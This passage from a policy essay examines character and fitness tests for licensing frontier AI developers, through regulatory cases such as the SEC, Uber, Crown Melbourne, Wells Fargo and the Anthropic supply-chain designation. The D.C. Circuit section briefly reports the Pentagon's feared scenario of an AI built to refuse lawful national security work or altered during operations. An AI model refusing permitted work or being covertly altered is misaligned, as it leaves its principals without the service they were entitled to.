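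In 2018, the SEC accused Elon Musk of misleading investors about a plan to take Tesla private, and he settled without admitting the allegation. The settlement disqualified Tesla and three private companies that he controlled, but SEC staff promptly gave all four a waiver. According to Velikonja, the private companies wrote in their requests that they had taken no remedial action, and Tesla listed only steps that the settlement already required. The alleged conduct hadn't happened at the private companies, but Musk still ran them, so if he was the reason for disqualifying them, that reason still applied.

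The SEC has also changed its policy on whether a company may negotiate its settlement and its waiver together. White said in 2015 that the agency would refuse a waiver where the misconduct justified refusal, however large the institution (LexBlog's *SEC Chair White Provides Views on Disqualifications and Waivers* (2015)). A later policy separated the two decisions so that companies couldn't use waivers as a "bargaining chip" (Gibson Dunn's *SEC Resets Stated Waiver Policy*). In September 2025 Chairman Paul Atkins had the agency consider them together again (Free Writings' *Statement by SEC Chairman on the Simultaneous Consideration of Settlement Offers* (2025)).

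Other proposals would change the bars themselves. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Reform Waiver Process for Disqualifications* describes a securities industry plan to let routine waivers take effect unless the SEC objected within ten business days, with a full review for intentional fraud. The SEC has proposed widening at least one bar. Under its May 2026 proposal, companies could not use a short registration form if they had been subject to certain antifraud orders, injunctions or convictions in the preceding three years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to the Registered Offering Framework* (2026).

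The supervisor should probably refuse a frontier license by default for a short list of proven conduct, such as knowingly giving it a false test result, and use discretion for everything else. A long list would cover so many applicants that exceptions would become routine, as they did at the SEC. The supervisor should publish its reasons whenever an applicant overcomes the presumption of refusal. It should also decide the license separately from any fine, so that a developer can't offer a larger payment in return for a license it doesn't deserve.

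### An invented applicant

Suppose a developer called Brackwater applies for its first frontier license in December. In March it released a model without the safety report it had promised to publish at the same time. The report appeared six weeks later. In May the supervisor, which was then testing models under a voluntary agreement, asked whether the model had failed any internal test for helping with cyberattacks. Brackwater's head of testing said it hadn't, but it had failed two runs out of nine. A newspaper published the results in August, and Brackwater corrected its answer the next day. In September the board removed the chief executive, then reinstated her eight days later after investors threatened to withdraw their money.

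The late report is the easiest incident to judge. The dates show that Brackwater published it six weeks after the deadline it had promised to meet, and a license would impose similar deadlines. But the company was late only once, the delay was modest, and nobody forced it to publish. Unless the report contained a warning that users had needed in March, this incident justifies no more than a firm reporting deadline in the license.

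The removal of the chief executive isn't misconduct, so the supervisor has to find out why it happened. If the directors removed her over a merger dispute, their reason has nothing to do with the license. If the minutes show they removed her because they first learned about the failed runs from the newspaper, the removal is further evidence about the false answer, and treating it as a separate offense would count the same misconduct twice. The reinstatement is relevant in either case, because it suggests that Brackwater's board can't enforce a decision against its chief executive.

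The false answer matters most because test logs prove it was false, and the head of testing was speaking for the company on a subject that the supervisor would ask about throughout the license. The correction deserves little credit because the truth was already public. The supervisor should also find out who learned of the mistake between May and August. If the head of testing misread the log, but executives noticed in June and said nothing, then the company deliberately left a careless answer uncorrected.

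Assume that the head of testing knew about the failed runs, that the chief executive approved the answer, and that both still have their jobs. Brackwater then has no good reply to a presumption of refusal. The supervisor should refuse the license and tell the company what would have to change before it applied again. Different facts would lead to different outcomes:

| | Those responsible remain | Those responsible have left |
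|---|---|---|
| The false answer was deliberate | Refuse | Defer while checking Brackwater's other answers; if they are accurate, grant a short license with direct access to test records |
| The false answer was careless, and nobody concealed it afterwards | Conditional license, with a new reporting process and outside checks of test results | The same, unless the process has already changed |

The departure of the people responsible for a false answer matters much more if the answer was deliberate than if it was careless. Carelessness usually comes from how a company works, and a new head of testing who inherits the same confusing logs may misread them too. Deceit depends more on particular people, but others may have known about the lie and kept quiet, so the supervisor needs to check the company's other answers before relying on the change. It should also check that those who left no longer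 have control, because a chief executive who resigns but keeps a controlling share of the votes can still decide what the company tells officials.

### Outcomes between refusal and a full license

The supervisor has several ways of dealing with a company like Brackwater, and it can combine most of them.

| Outcome | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The company deceived the supervisor, and the people responsible remain | Customers may lose a service they need |
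| Deferral | One missing fact would settle the case, and the supervisor can soon get it | Without a deadline, it becomes a refusal without reasons |
| Short license | The company has changed, but only recently | The supervisor must be ready to refuse renewal |
| Conditional license | The problem is specific, such as unreliable test records | Useless if the company controls the evidence of compliance |
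| Removal of named managers | The evidence points to particular people | Their successors may face the same pressures |
| Growth limit | The company has outgrown its controls | Hard to define for AI |
| Appointed monitor | Officials can't rely on the company's own account | Expensive, and the monitor may grow too close to the company |

Removing managers would be especially useful at Brackwater because its board has already tried and failed to do so. The investors who forced the directors to give way in September couldn't overrule a regulator. But because removal could end a manager's career, the regulator would need to prove its case against each one and give them a chance to answer.

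A simple model helps to show when a middle course is worth taking. Suppose that licensing a company that conceals safety facts costs society 100 units on average, and that refusing an honest company costs 50. A conditional license costs 10 to run, whoever holds it, and prevents 70% of the harm from a concealing company. If *p* is the probability that the applicant conceals, the expected costs are:

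- full license: 100*p*
- conditional license: 10 + 30*p*
- refusal: 50(1 − *p*)

The full license has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 14%, the conditional license between 14% and 50%, and refusal above 50%. In the earlier Bayesian example, a single lapse raised the probability of concealment to 31%, which favors a conditional license. If the supervisor could only grant a full license or refuse, it would refuse above 33%, so this company would get a full license despite the moderate doubt.

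That result depends on the conditions working against a dishonest company. If the company can falsify its records, as Hamlin Testing Laboratories did, the conditions might prevent only 20% of the harm. The conditional license would then cost 10 + 80*p*, and it would not be the best choice at any value of *p*. It would add expense for honest companies and hardly restrain dishonest ones.

### Uber in London

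London's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL), licenses companies that take bookings for private hire cars, and it must be satisfied that each one is a fit and proper person. It gave Uber a five-year license in 2012 but refused to renew it in September 2017. According to *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019), TfL complained that Uber had misled TfL in 2014 about how Uber processed bookings, had access to software called Greyball that could help it evade regulators, and had behaved irresponsibly on matters affecting public safety.

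Other companies in the Uber group had used Greyball outside Britain, which raised the question of whether it should count against Uber London. TfL decided that it should, partly because some of Uber London's directors were also responsible for the places where it was used, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018). A supervisor could use the same reasoning if an AI developer's foreign subsidiary had deceived local officials.

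Uber appealed to a magistrates' court, which had to decide whether the company was fit at the time of the hearing. In January 2018 Uber was still disputing TfL's complaints. By June it accepted that the refusal had been justified and argued that it had since changed. It had new governance and a new chair for its London board, and it had agreed to an independent check on its systems. TfL stayed neutral. The chief magistrate found Uber fit but granted it only a 15-month license, because the changes were so recent that TfL needed time to test them. The Mayor of London (2018) said that the refusal had forced Uber to overhaul its operations, and the timing of Uber's concessions supports this.

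A group representing taxi drivers then argued that the magistrate had unlawfully put an unfit company on probation. Burnett and Supperstone, in the High Court, rejected the challenge because the magistrate had found Uber fit at the time of her decision. But everyone in the case agreed that she had no power to grant a provisional license under a weaker test. British law therefore allowed a short license for a company whose reforms were new, but not for one that had yet to reform. Congress would have to decide whether an AI supervisor could license a developer that had not yet reformed.

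Serious new problems arose during the 15 months. Unauthorized people put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts, and 24 of them made 14,788 trips. Uber told TfL that it had dealt with the fault while it was still investigating, and needed four audits to find all the cases. Uber had also been convicted of letting two drivers work without proper insurance, its second conviction of that kind. Consultants hired by TfL found that Uber's procedures for changing its software were below the expected standard. In November 2019 TfL refused to renew the license again.

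Uber hardly disputed these facts in its second appeal. *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020), the Westminster Magistrates' Court judgment, explains why it still won. Judge Ikram called the board's interventions "critical in my decision". The directors had demanded to know why drivers with forged documents got through, and had ordered the immediate suspension of suspected drivers. A regional manager and the non-executive chair of the London board admitted the company's failures frankly in court. KPMG, hired by Uber, found that the software procedures had improved, and PA Consulting, hired by TfL, agreed. Regulatory breaches had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020.

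The judge found that Uber had given TfL the wrong impression about the photo fraud, but attributed this to "misplaced optimism rather than an attempt to mislead". He said that fitness was "not a test of perfection" and granted an 18-month license with conditions. Uber had to pay TfL's costs of about £375,000.

The best evidence in Uber's favor was the report from PA Consulting, because the regulator had chosen the firm. The fall in breaches is weaker evidence, because Britain was in lockdown for much of the second quarter of 2020, so Uber probably made far fewer trips, and the judgment gives no rate per trip. The witnesses' frankness is weaker still, since by then they had good reason to sound sorry. The judge partly recognized this, saying that insight alone was not enough. A stricter judge might also have asked whether a company that had misled TfL in 2014 and given it a false impression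 in 2019 had a lasting problem with candor. Local Government Lawyer's *Uber and the fit and proper person test* points out that Uber committed many breaches during the license that was supposed to prove it had reformed.

Uber kept carrying passengers while it appealed, so TfL could refuse the license without stranding the 3 million Londoners who used the service. Uber also had a strong reason to reform before the 2020 hearing, which even covered a data failure from that April that had let two drivers work with expired insurance. An AI supervisor could allow the same for models already in use, but it would be reckless to let a company train a more dangerous model while its appeal was pending.

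### Crown Melbourne

Crown Melbourne has run the only casino in Melbourne since the 1990s. In October 2021 a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to gather evidence, found it unsuitable to hold its license. According to the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024), the inquiry found that Crown had encouraged people to gamble beyond their means, underpaid its taxes, facilitated or ignored money laundering, and given regulators false information. Crown had also obstructed investigations, for example by redacting documents unnecessarily and misusing claims of legal privilege.

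Few licensing records are worse than Crown's, yet the inquiry recommended against immediate cancellation. Closing the casino would have hurt its employees, its suppliers and the state's economy, and the inquiry thought Crown was able and willing to reform. The Victorian Government's *Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence* describes how Crown got two years to do so, and how the government appointed a barrister, Stephen O'Bryan, as special manager to oversee its affairs and report on its progress from January 2022.

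One critic complained to a local newspaper that Crown had become "too big to fail and too big to regulate" (Southbank Local News' *Royal Commission "didn't go hard" enough on Crown*). But the arrangement was stricter than an ordinary second chance, because the law would cancel the license automatically at the end of the two years unless the regulator was "clearly satisfied" that Crown was suitable again and that letting it keep the license was in the public interest. Uncertainty therefore counted against Crown, and officials couldn't keep Crown open by delaying the decision.

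The regulator also prepared for Crown to lose its license. In *Crown Melbourne Ltd*, the regulator's chair, Thorn (2024), explained that Crown had never had a workable plan for handing over the casino if that happened. For its own "Plan B", the regulator persuaded the government to strengthen the law on statutory managers, hired an insolvency adviser who could step in to run the casino, and made legal arrangements with Crown's owner for a smooth handover. Thorn said the plan was essential whichever way the decision went, because without it nobody could be sure that a finding of suitability wasn't driven by fear of disruption. Crown paid for this work and for the special manager.

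Crown changed a lot in those two years. The investment firm Blackstone bought its parent company, and the regulator approved the sale on condition that the new owner didn't interfere with Crown Melbourne's managers. Most of the board is now independent. The parent company's former executive chairman, whose influence the inquiry had criticized, no longer has an interest in it. Crown paid the regulator A$250 million in fines. The special manager produced four reports, nearly 4,000 pages in all, and found no evidence that the systemic misconduct had continued. Some of his evidence came from confidential talks with employees, which VGCCC (2024) left out of the published version of his final report. A monitor at an AI developer could protect sources in the same way.

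In March 2024 the regulator announced that it was clearly satisfied that Crown was suitable. Crown may not have finished reforming. Its risk and compliance strategies were still under way, and the regulator ordered it to complete its changes to governance and its controls against financial crime. The regulator had also observed that Crown didn't behave like a suitable company just after the inquiry, so its good behavior was fairly new. Still, the regulator had better evidence than the London courts had about Uber. Changes of owner, directors and law are much harder to reverse than a change of tone, and the special manager had watched Crown from the inside.

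A special manager would be harder to arrange at an AI developer than at a casino. The manager would need enough technical knowledge to recognize a misleading test, and access to some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. Keeping the business going under a statutory manager would be harder still. Casino dealers usually stay when the owner changes, but in 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together over a decision about who should run the company.

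### Wells Fargo's asset cap

The American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, among other abuses. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered it not to grow beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the bank had pursued growth without managing the risks, and its systems had kept serious problems from reaching the board. The cap would last until the bank's governance and controls improved sufficiently. While it was in place, the bank could still take deposits and make loans.

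The announcement also said that Wells Fargo would replace four directors that year. According to Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, the order didn't require this, so the bank presumably agreed to it. The Federal Reserve published letters criticizing the board and two former leaders by name.

The cap was a severe penalty. From the end of 2017 to early 2025, other large American banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8%, while Wells Fargo's barely changed (*Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*). Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who studied the cap, said it had cost the bank 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits (InsuranceNewsNet, *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*). The Federal Reserve imposed this penalty without closing a branch, which answers much of the worry about punishing a company that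 people depend on.

Dependence still weakened the cap once. During the coronavirus pandemic, the government wanted banks to lend quickly to small businesses, and the Federal Reserve agreed not to count loans under two emergency programs towards the cap. According to Dodd Frank Update, the exception was to last only as long as the programs did. This was reasonable because it exempted only the lending the public needed. A supervisor could likewise let a restricted developer release an urgent security tool without lifting its other limits.

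The cap lasted more than seven years. Federal Reserve (2025) announced its removal after outside reviews and its own assessment found that the bank had met the conditions, and Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order the following March. Campbell, in *Wells shed its asset cap*, reports that some observers blamed the regulator for the delay. Karen Petrou, a financial policy consultant, argued that supervisors should have increased the penalty if Wells Fargo kept failing to comply, so that it would act faster. Her criticism seems fair, since Wells Fargo risked only a longer cap, while Crown faced cancellation after two years.

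An equivalent limit on an AI developer would be harder to define. A bank's assets appear on its balance sheet, but a cap on the computing power used for training would loosen as methods improved. If developers learned to get three times as much from the same computing power each year, a company under a fixed cap could get nine times as much after two years. A cap on the number of customers would be easy to measure, but it would not restrict the use of a dangerous model inside the company. It may be simpler to forbid the developer from training anything more capable than its current best model, as measured by the supervisor's own tests, until it has fixed the problem.

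### Refusing a leading developer

Suppose a developer's models run software in hospitals, banks and government departments. If its executives believe no official would dare refuse it a license, the threat of refusal won't influence them. The earlier cost model shows how dependence weakens the threat. If refusing an honest company costs 300 units instead of 50, the supervisor should choose refusal over a conditional license only when the probability of concealment is above about 88%, rather than 50%. The large company can therefore avoid refusal despite much stronger evidence against it, even though it is no more honest.

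The supervisor can make refusal less disruptive by not treating a license as all or nothing. Customers depend on the models they already use, but the greatest new dangers come from models that don't exist yet. The supervisor could therefore refuse permission for the next model and let the developer keep running the current ones under supervision, as the Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo serve its existing customers. This wouldn't work if the misconduct cast doubt on the current models, for example because the company had falsified their safety tests. The supervisor would then have to repeat those tests before deciding which models could stay in use.

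Preparation would further reduce the harm caused by refusing a license. Before granting a large developer its first license, the regulator could require a plan for moving essential customers to another supplier. Government departments could keep contracts with at least two developers and practice switching between them. If these measures reduced the harm from refusal from 300 units to 100, the threshold would fall from 88% to about 69%. A government that relies on one company for military or intelligence work will still find refusal very difficult, and it should probably admit this when it signs the contract rather than when the license comes up for renewal.

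A deferral or a ban on new training is also a serious threat, even if nobody believes the government would shut the company down. Wells Fargo survived seven years without growing, but a developer might lose its lead and some of its researchers in six months. Because a pause can do this much damage, the supervisor shouldn't impose a long one over a minor lapse.

The main danger of intermediate outcomes is that large companies will always get them and small ones won't. EAK Group, the used-car dealer, lost its application because it refused to answer questions, while Crown kept its casino after giving regulators false information. Famous cases aren't a representative sample, and Crown was heavily penalized, but the SEC's waivers suggest a similar pattern. If developers come to expect the same treatment, they will see a conditional license as the worst penalty for misconduct and decide whether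 the misconduct is worth the risk.

A supervisor can prevent this by stating at the start what will happen if the company doesn't meet the conditions. Crown's license would have ended automatically, and Uber's license was short, so TfL could soon refuse it again, and did. For a developer, the order could end permission to train new models on a fixed date unless the supervisor finds, from evidence it has gathered itself, that the company has met every condition. The supervisor should offer the same terms to small applicants with similar records, and share the cost of the checks with those that can't pay for them.

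Intermediate outcomes work best for companies with weak controls or new reforms. They work poorly when a developer has deliberately deceived the supervisor and the same people remain in charge, because no monitor can watch every conversation in which someone might decide to hide a result. The supervisor could make removing those people a condition of any license. If the company refuses, perhaps because the chief executive controls its votes, the supervisor should deny permission for new models, however many customers it has.

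## Keeping the test from arbitrary or political use

A supervisor that can demand a chief executive's removal could use that power to punish an executive for criticizing the government. It could also treat a company's lawsuits, or its refusal to do officials a favor, as signs of bad character. This is probably the most serious objection to judging developers by their records, because officials have misused character tests before.

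In the 1950s, California's bar examiners refused to let Raphael Konigsberg practice law because he had not proved his good moral character. He had criticized American policy in newspaper columns, and he would not tell the examiners whether he had been a Communist. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1957, warning that such a vague test can be "a dangerous instrument for arbitrary and discriminatory denial". The examiners then asked him the same questions, he again declined to answer, and in 1961 the Court let them refuse him for obstructing their inquiry.

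Officials could treat an AI developer the same way. If they couldn't lawfully deny it a license for its opinions, they could ask about those opinions and deny the license if it didn't answer. A supervisor that gives great weight to candor therefore needs limits on what it may ask as well as on what it may consider.

### The designation of Anthropic

The American military had used Anthropic's models since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms allowing "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would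 declare it a supply chain risk, or might compel it to supply its models under the Defense Production Act, a law for goods essential to national security.

Anthropic refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. His department completed the paperwork on March 3. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) says that using the older of the two laws involved against an American company appears to be unprecedented. Earlier targets included Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei. Some Republicans objected too. Senator Thom Tillis called the administration's conduct "sophomoric", according to *Sen. Schiff “drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic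 spying”* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Exclude a supplier from an agency's purchases of information technology |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
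| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |

The government's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that the company could disable or alter its models during a military operation, and that this risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government on narrower grounds. He argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

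Anthropic answered that officials were punishing it for its public statements. It also submitted evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government didn't dispute this evidence but argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures and that its reasons appeared pretextual. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the formal designation, he emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In Lin's view, the government's only remaining ground specific to Anthropic was "trust".

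The judges in Washington were more willing to accept that ground. At the May hearing, two of the three suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The court attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms and not to its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to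 Agree* (2026).

The courts disagreed partly because the second statute is worded more broadly and doesn't require an adversary. The government had argued that the two designations were separate actions raising different issues (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). But the courts also disagreed about why officials had acted. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions pointed to a narrower kind of threat.

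For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work. Lin's ruling covers the other designation, the ban on dealings with contractors, and most of the agencies that carried out Trump's order. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

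The Pentagon had a fair reason to prefer a supplier with fewer restrictions, and both sides accept that it may choose one. But the dispute is much weaker evidence that Anthropic has bad character. The company stated its terms openly, and Lin found that the government had no articulable basis for believing that it had interfered with military operations or planned to. If a licensing supervisor treated open refusal as a sign of future sabotage, any developer that said its models wouldn't do something could fail the test.

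A license denial would stop a developer from training or releasing a model for anyone, whereas a supplier excluded under the designation can still sell to other customers. The Pentagon had to make a finding against Anthropic, but a license applicant normally has to prove its own case, so a hostile official would only need to remain unconvinced. On the other hand, a refused developer would have stronger free-speech protection. When the government acts as a buyer, courts balance a contractor's right to speak against the government's interests. Lin held that this balancing didn't apply because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract. There should be even less reason to apply it to a licensing decision, which is plainly regulation.

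### Broadcast licenses as pressure

Officials can use a license to pressure a company without revoking it. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, President Nixon told aides that the newspaper would have trouble renewing its television licenses. Within months, groups that included some of his allies challenged the license renewals for its two Florida stations. The Post kept both licenses, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later put the legal costs at more than $1 million.

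In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, criticized remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said the agency could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and brought it back six days later. Carr denied having threatened anyone's license, and ABC and the stations may also have had commercial reasons for taking the show off the air. But companies can't easily ignore such a remark when they need the regulator's approval, and several needed the FCC to approve mergers or renewals. The agency later began its early review of ABC's licenses.

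A record of minor violations gives officials more to bargain with. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's of London if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that this would violate the First Amendment if true. An AI supervisor with a long list of a developer's late reports and small lapses could privately make the developer a similar offer. The supervisor should therefore have to log its contacts with applicants and put any demand in writing. Developers are especially exposed to this kind of pressure under the present informal system of federal approval, because officials can delay a release without issuing a decision that a court could review.

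### Limits in American law

Due process generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something a person has a right to. A first-time applicant doesn't yet have a license to lose. Partly for this reason, Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats due process as a negligible obstacle to approval rules for AI, but it advises legislators to define when a developer becomes entitled to proceed.

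That seems right for a refusal based on a model's test results, but a refusal for dishonesty also damages the company's name. American courts protect people from official stigma when it comes with the loss of a legal right or status. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to Hesai, a sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. Without a specific reason for urgency, the government had to disclose its unclassified evidence and let Hesai answer it before applying the label. A developer refused for bad character could make a similar argument, though it would have to show that it lost more than its reputation.

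Notice also prevents mistakes. Michael's memo assumed that Anthropic could access models already installed on military systems. The company could have corrected this in a single letter, but it didn't see the reasons until after it had sued.

A supervisor would also have to give genuine reasons that fit the evidence. Federal courts set aside decisions that ignore an important part of the problem or rest on a pretext. And the law must be clear enough for a company to know what it forbids. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out FCC sanctions over brief swearing and nudity on television because the agency had announced its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. A licensing rule that required only "responsible conduct" would be open to the same challenge.

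The First Amendment protects lobbying, lawsuits and public criticism of officials. It may also protect some of what a license would control. Mark and Scher think it probably covers the algorithms used to build models but not the weights. Even if it does cover the algorithms, they think courts would probably allow an approval system with adequate procedures. Those procedures would have to be fast, because in a 1965 film censorship case the Supreme Court required a quick decision from the censor and a quick route to a judge. Mark and Scher doubt that ordinary agency procedure can keep up with AI.

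To prove retaliation, a company must show that it did something the Constitution protects, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from doing it again, and that the protected activity was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway. Suppose a developer has lied about a failed test and has also sued the supervisor. The refusal should survive if the supervisor has refused other applicants for the same lie, but it would be hard to defend if a competitor that told the same lie and had not sued got a conditional license. Some developers might pick a public fight with the supervisor so that they can later call a refusal retaliation, but consistent decisions would defeat that tactic too.

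Court review is weaker when officials cite national security. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its final ruling came more than six months after Anthropic filed, whereas the San Francisco court had blocked the other designation within a month. A frontier developer couldn't wait that long for a ruling, so a licensing statute should set the courts a deadline.

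### The British sequence of notices

In Britain, before the FCA refuses a license, it must send the applicant a warning notice with the proposed decision and the reasons for it. The applicant has at least 14 days to reply. At least one person who didn't gather the evidence must take part in the decision. If the FCA still wants to refuse, it issues a decision notice, and the applicant can take the case to the Upper Tribunal. Neither side may publish this kind of warning notice, so an applicant that answers the allegations successfully can keep its reputation.

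Hegseth nearly reversed the British sequence. He announced the conclusion publicly, then his staff wrote down the reasons, and then Anthropic had thirty days to ask the same department to reconsider. The British sequence makes it harder to invent reasons afterwards, because the regulator has to put its reasons in writing before it hears the applicant's answer.

The FCA's process gives only partial protection. The tribunal can't grant a license itself, and senior FCA staff now make many of the decisions that a more independent committee used to make. The process is also slow. The FCA refused EAK Group, a used-car dealer, in June 2024, and the tribunal ruled the following year. A frontier developer would need more than 14 days to answer a serious allegation, and a ruling in much less than a year.

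### Safeguards and what they cost

Publishing the criteria is the easiest way to guard against favoritism. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal on the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models under the current executive order. The order doesn't define who qualifies, so officials could reward companies they already know. But if criteria are published, companies will do what they require and little more.

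A closed list of relevant conduct would go further. It could cover false statements to authorities, broken license conditions and safety promises, concealed incidents, and retaliation against people who report problems. The supervisor could ask only about these subjects, and an independent officer could rule on disputed questions, which would prevent a repeat of Konigsberg's case. But companies will eventually find a form of misconduct that isn't on the list, such as secretly paying an evaluator. The supervisor should be able to add to the list by a public rule that applies only to later conduct, though some bad applicants would get through in the meantime.

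The statute should also exclude lawful advocacy by name: lobbying, litigation, criticism of officials, political donations, and refusing to sell to the government. Advocacy that contains a lie is harder to handle. If a developer gives a legislature invented test results, the supervisor should be able to count that against the developer, but officials who dislike a company may call its opinions false. They should have to prove that the statement was one of fact and that the company knew it was untrue. Some misleading lobbying would then go unpunished, but the protection against abuse justifies that.

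A look-back period stops officials from searching a company's whole history for an excuse to deny a license. Five years would fit the American evidence on financial advisers, whose risk of new misconduct fell steeply over roughly that time. A fixed limit rewards companies that hide misconduct well, so for concealed conduct the period should start when the supervisor discovers it.

Separating investigators from decision-makers would have made a difference in Anthropic's case. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal raises a similar concern about the director of the National Security Agency, who helps set the thresholds for powerful models and then decides which models meet them. The proposal recommends having outside federally funded research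 centers do the testing, at a cost of roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Investigating conduct might cost less than this technical testing. Staffing may be the harder problem, since few people both understand frontier models and have no ties to a developer. At a minimum, officials who buy AI from a company should have no part in licensing that company.

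Published reasons let outsiders compare cases, but they can reveal security weaknesses or an informant's identity. The supervisor could put that material in a confidential annex for the court and the applicant's security-cleared lawyers. It should ask every applicant the same questions and record how it treated similar lapses at other developers. If six developers have similar lapses and the supervisor refuses only the one that has sued it, the refusal alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because a random choice would pick that company one time in six. The written comparisons could reveal much more about why it was refused, but they would take time and require investigators to examine companies that nobody has accused.

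Political use would still be possible. All three federal bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire at will. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association, complains that the court's broad reading of "supply chain risk" leaves contractors unsure what could get them excluded. A character test with undefined terms would create the same uncertainty for AI developers, and many would respond by keeping quiet. If Congress isn't willing to define the test narrowly, it would be safer to license models on technical evidence alone.

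### Conduct from before the law

The first applicants would have built their records before they could know what a license required. The Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after they acted, but the Supreme Court has long distinguished punishment from a test of fitness. In 1898 it allowed New York to bar a doctor from practicing because of a twenty-year-old abortion conviction, even though the state had passed the law barring him after he was convicted. The Court treated the conviction as evidence of his character.

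The Supreme Court had reached a different result in 1867. Missouri had required clergymen and others to swear that they had never sympathized with the Confederacy, and a Catholic priest had preached without taking the oath. The Court struck down the requirement, partly because much of the conduct it covered had nothing to do with fitness for the profession. Under these cases, a supervisor could probably consider a false safety report from 2025, because honest reporting is a central duty of a license holder. Congress would have a much weaker legal case if it barred companies for having opposed AI regulation, or drafted the list of disqualifying conduct to catch one developer.

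Counting conduct from before the licensing law can be unfair even if it is lawful. Lying to officials was wrong, and often criminal, well before anyone proposed a frontier license, so a company has little reason to complain if a supervisor counts it. It is less clear that counting a broken voluntary commitment is fair. The company knew that people might rely on its promise, but not that breaking it could lead to the denial of a license, and it might have promised less if it had known. The supervisor should therefore give such a broken promise less weight than a similar breach after the law takes effect. Earlier conduct should never automatically bar a company from getting a license.

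It would be better to give every developer, say, 90 days to disclose its past lapses on the closed list, with substantial credit for those nobody else had found. A false account of a 2024 lapse in that disclosure would be new misconduct, committed under a rule the developer already knew. Ignoring all earlier conduct would be simpler, but it would leave the supervisor with almost no evidence in the first round and would treat careful and careless companies alike.
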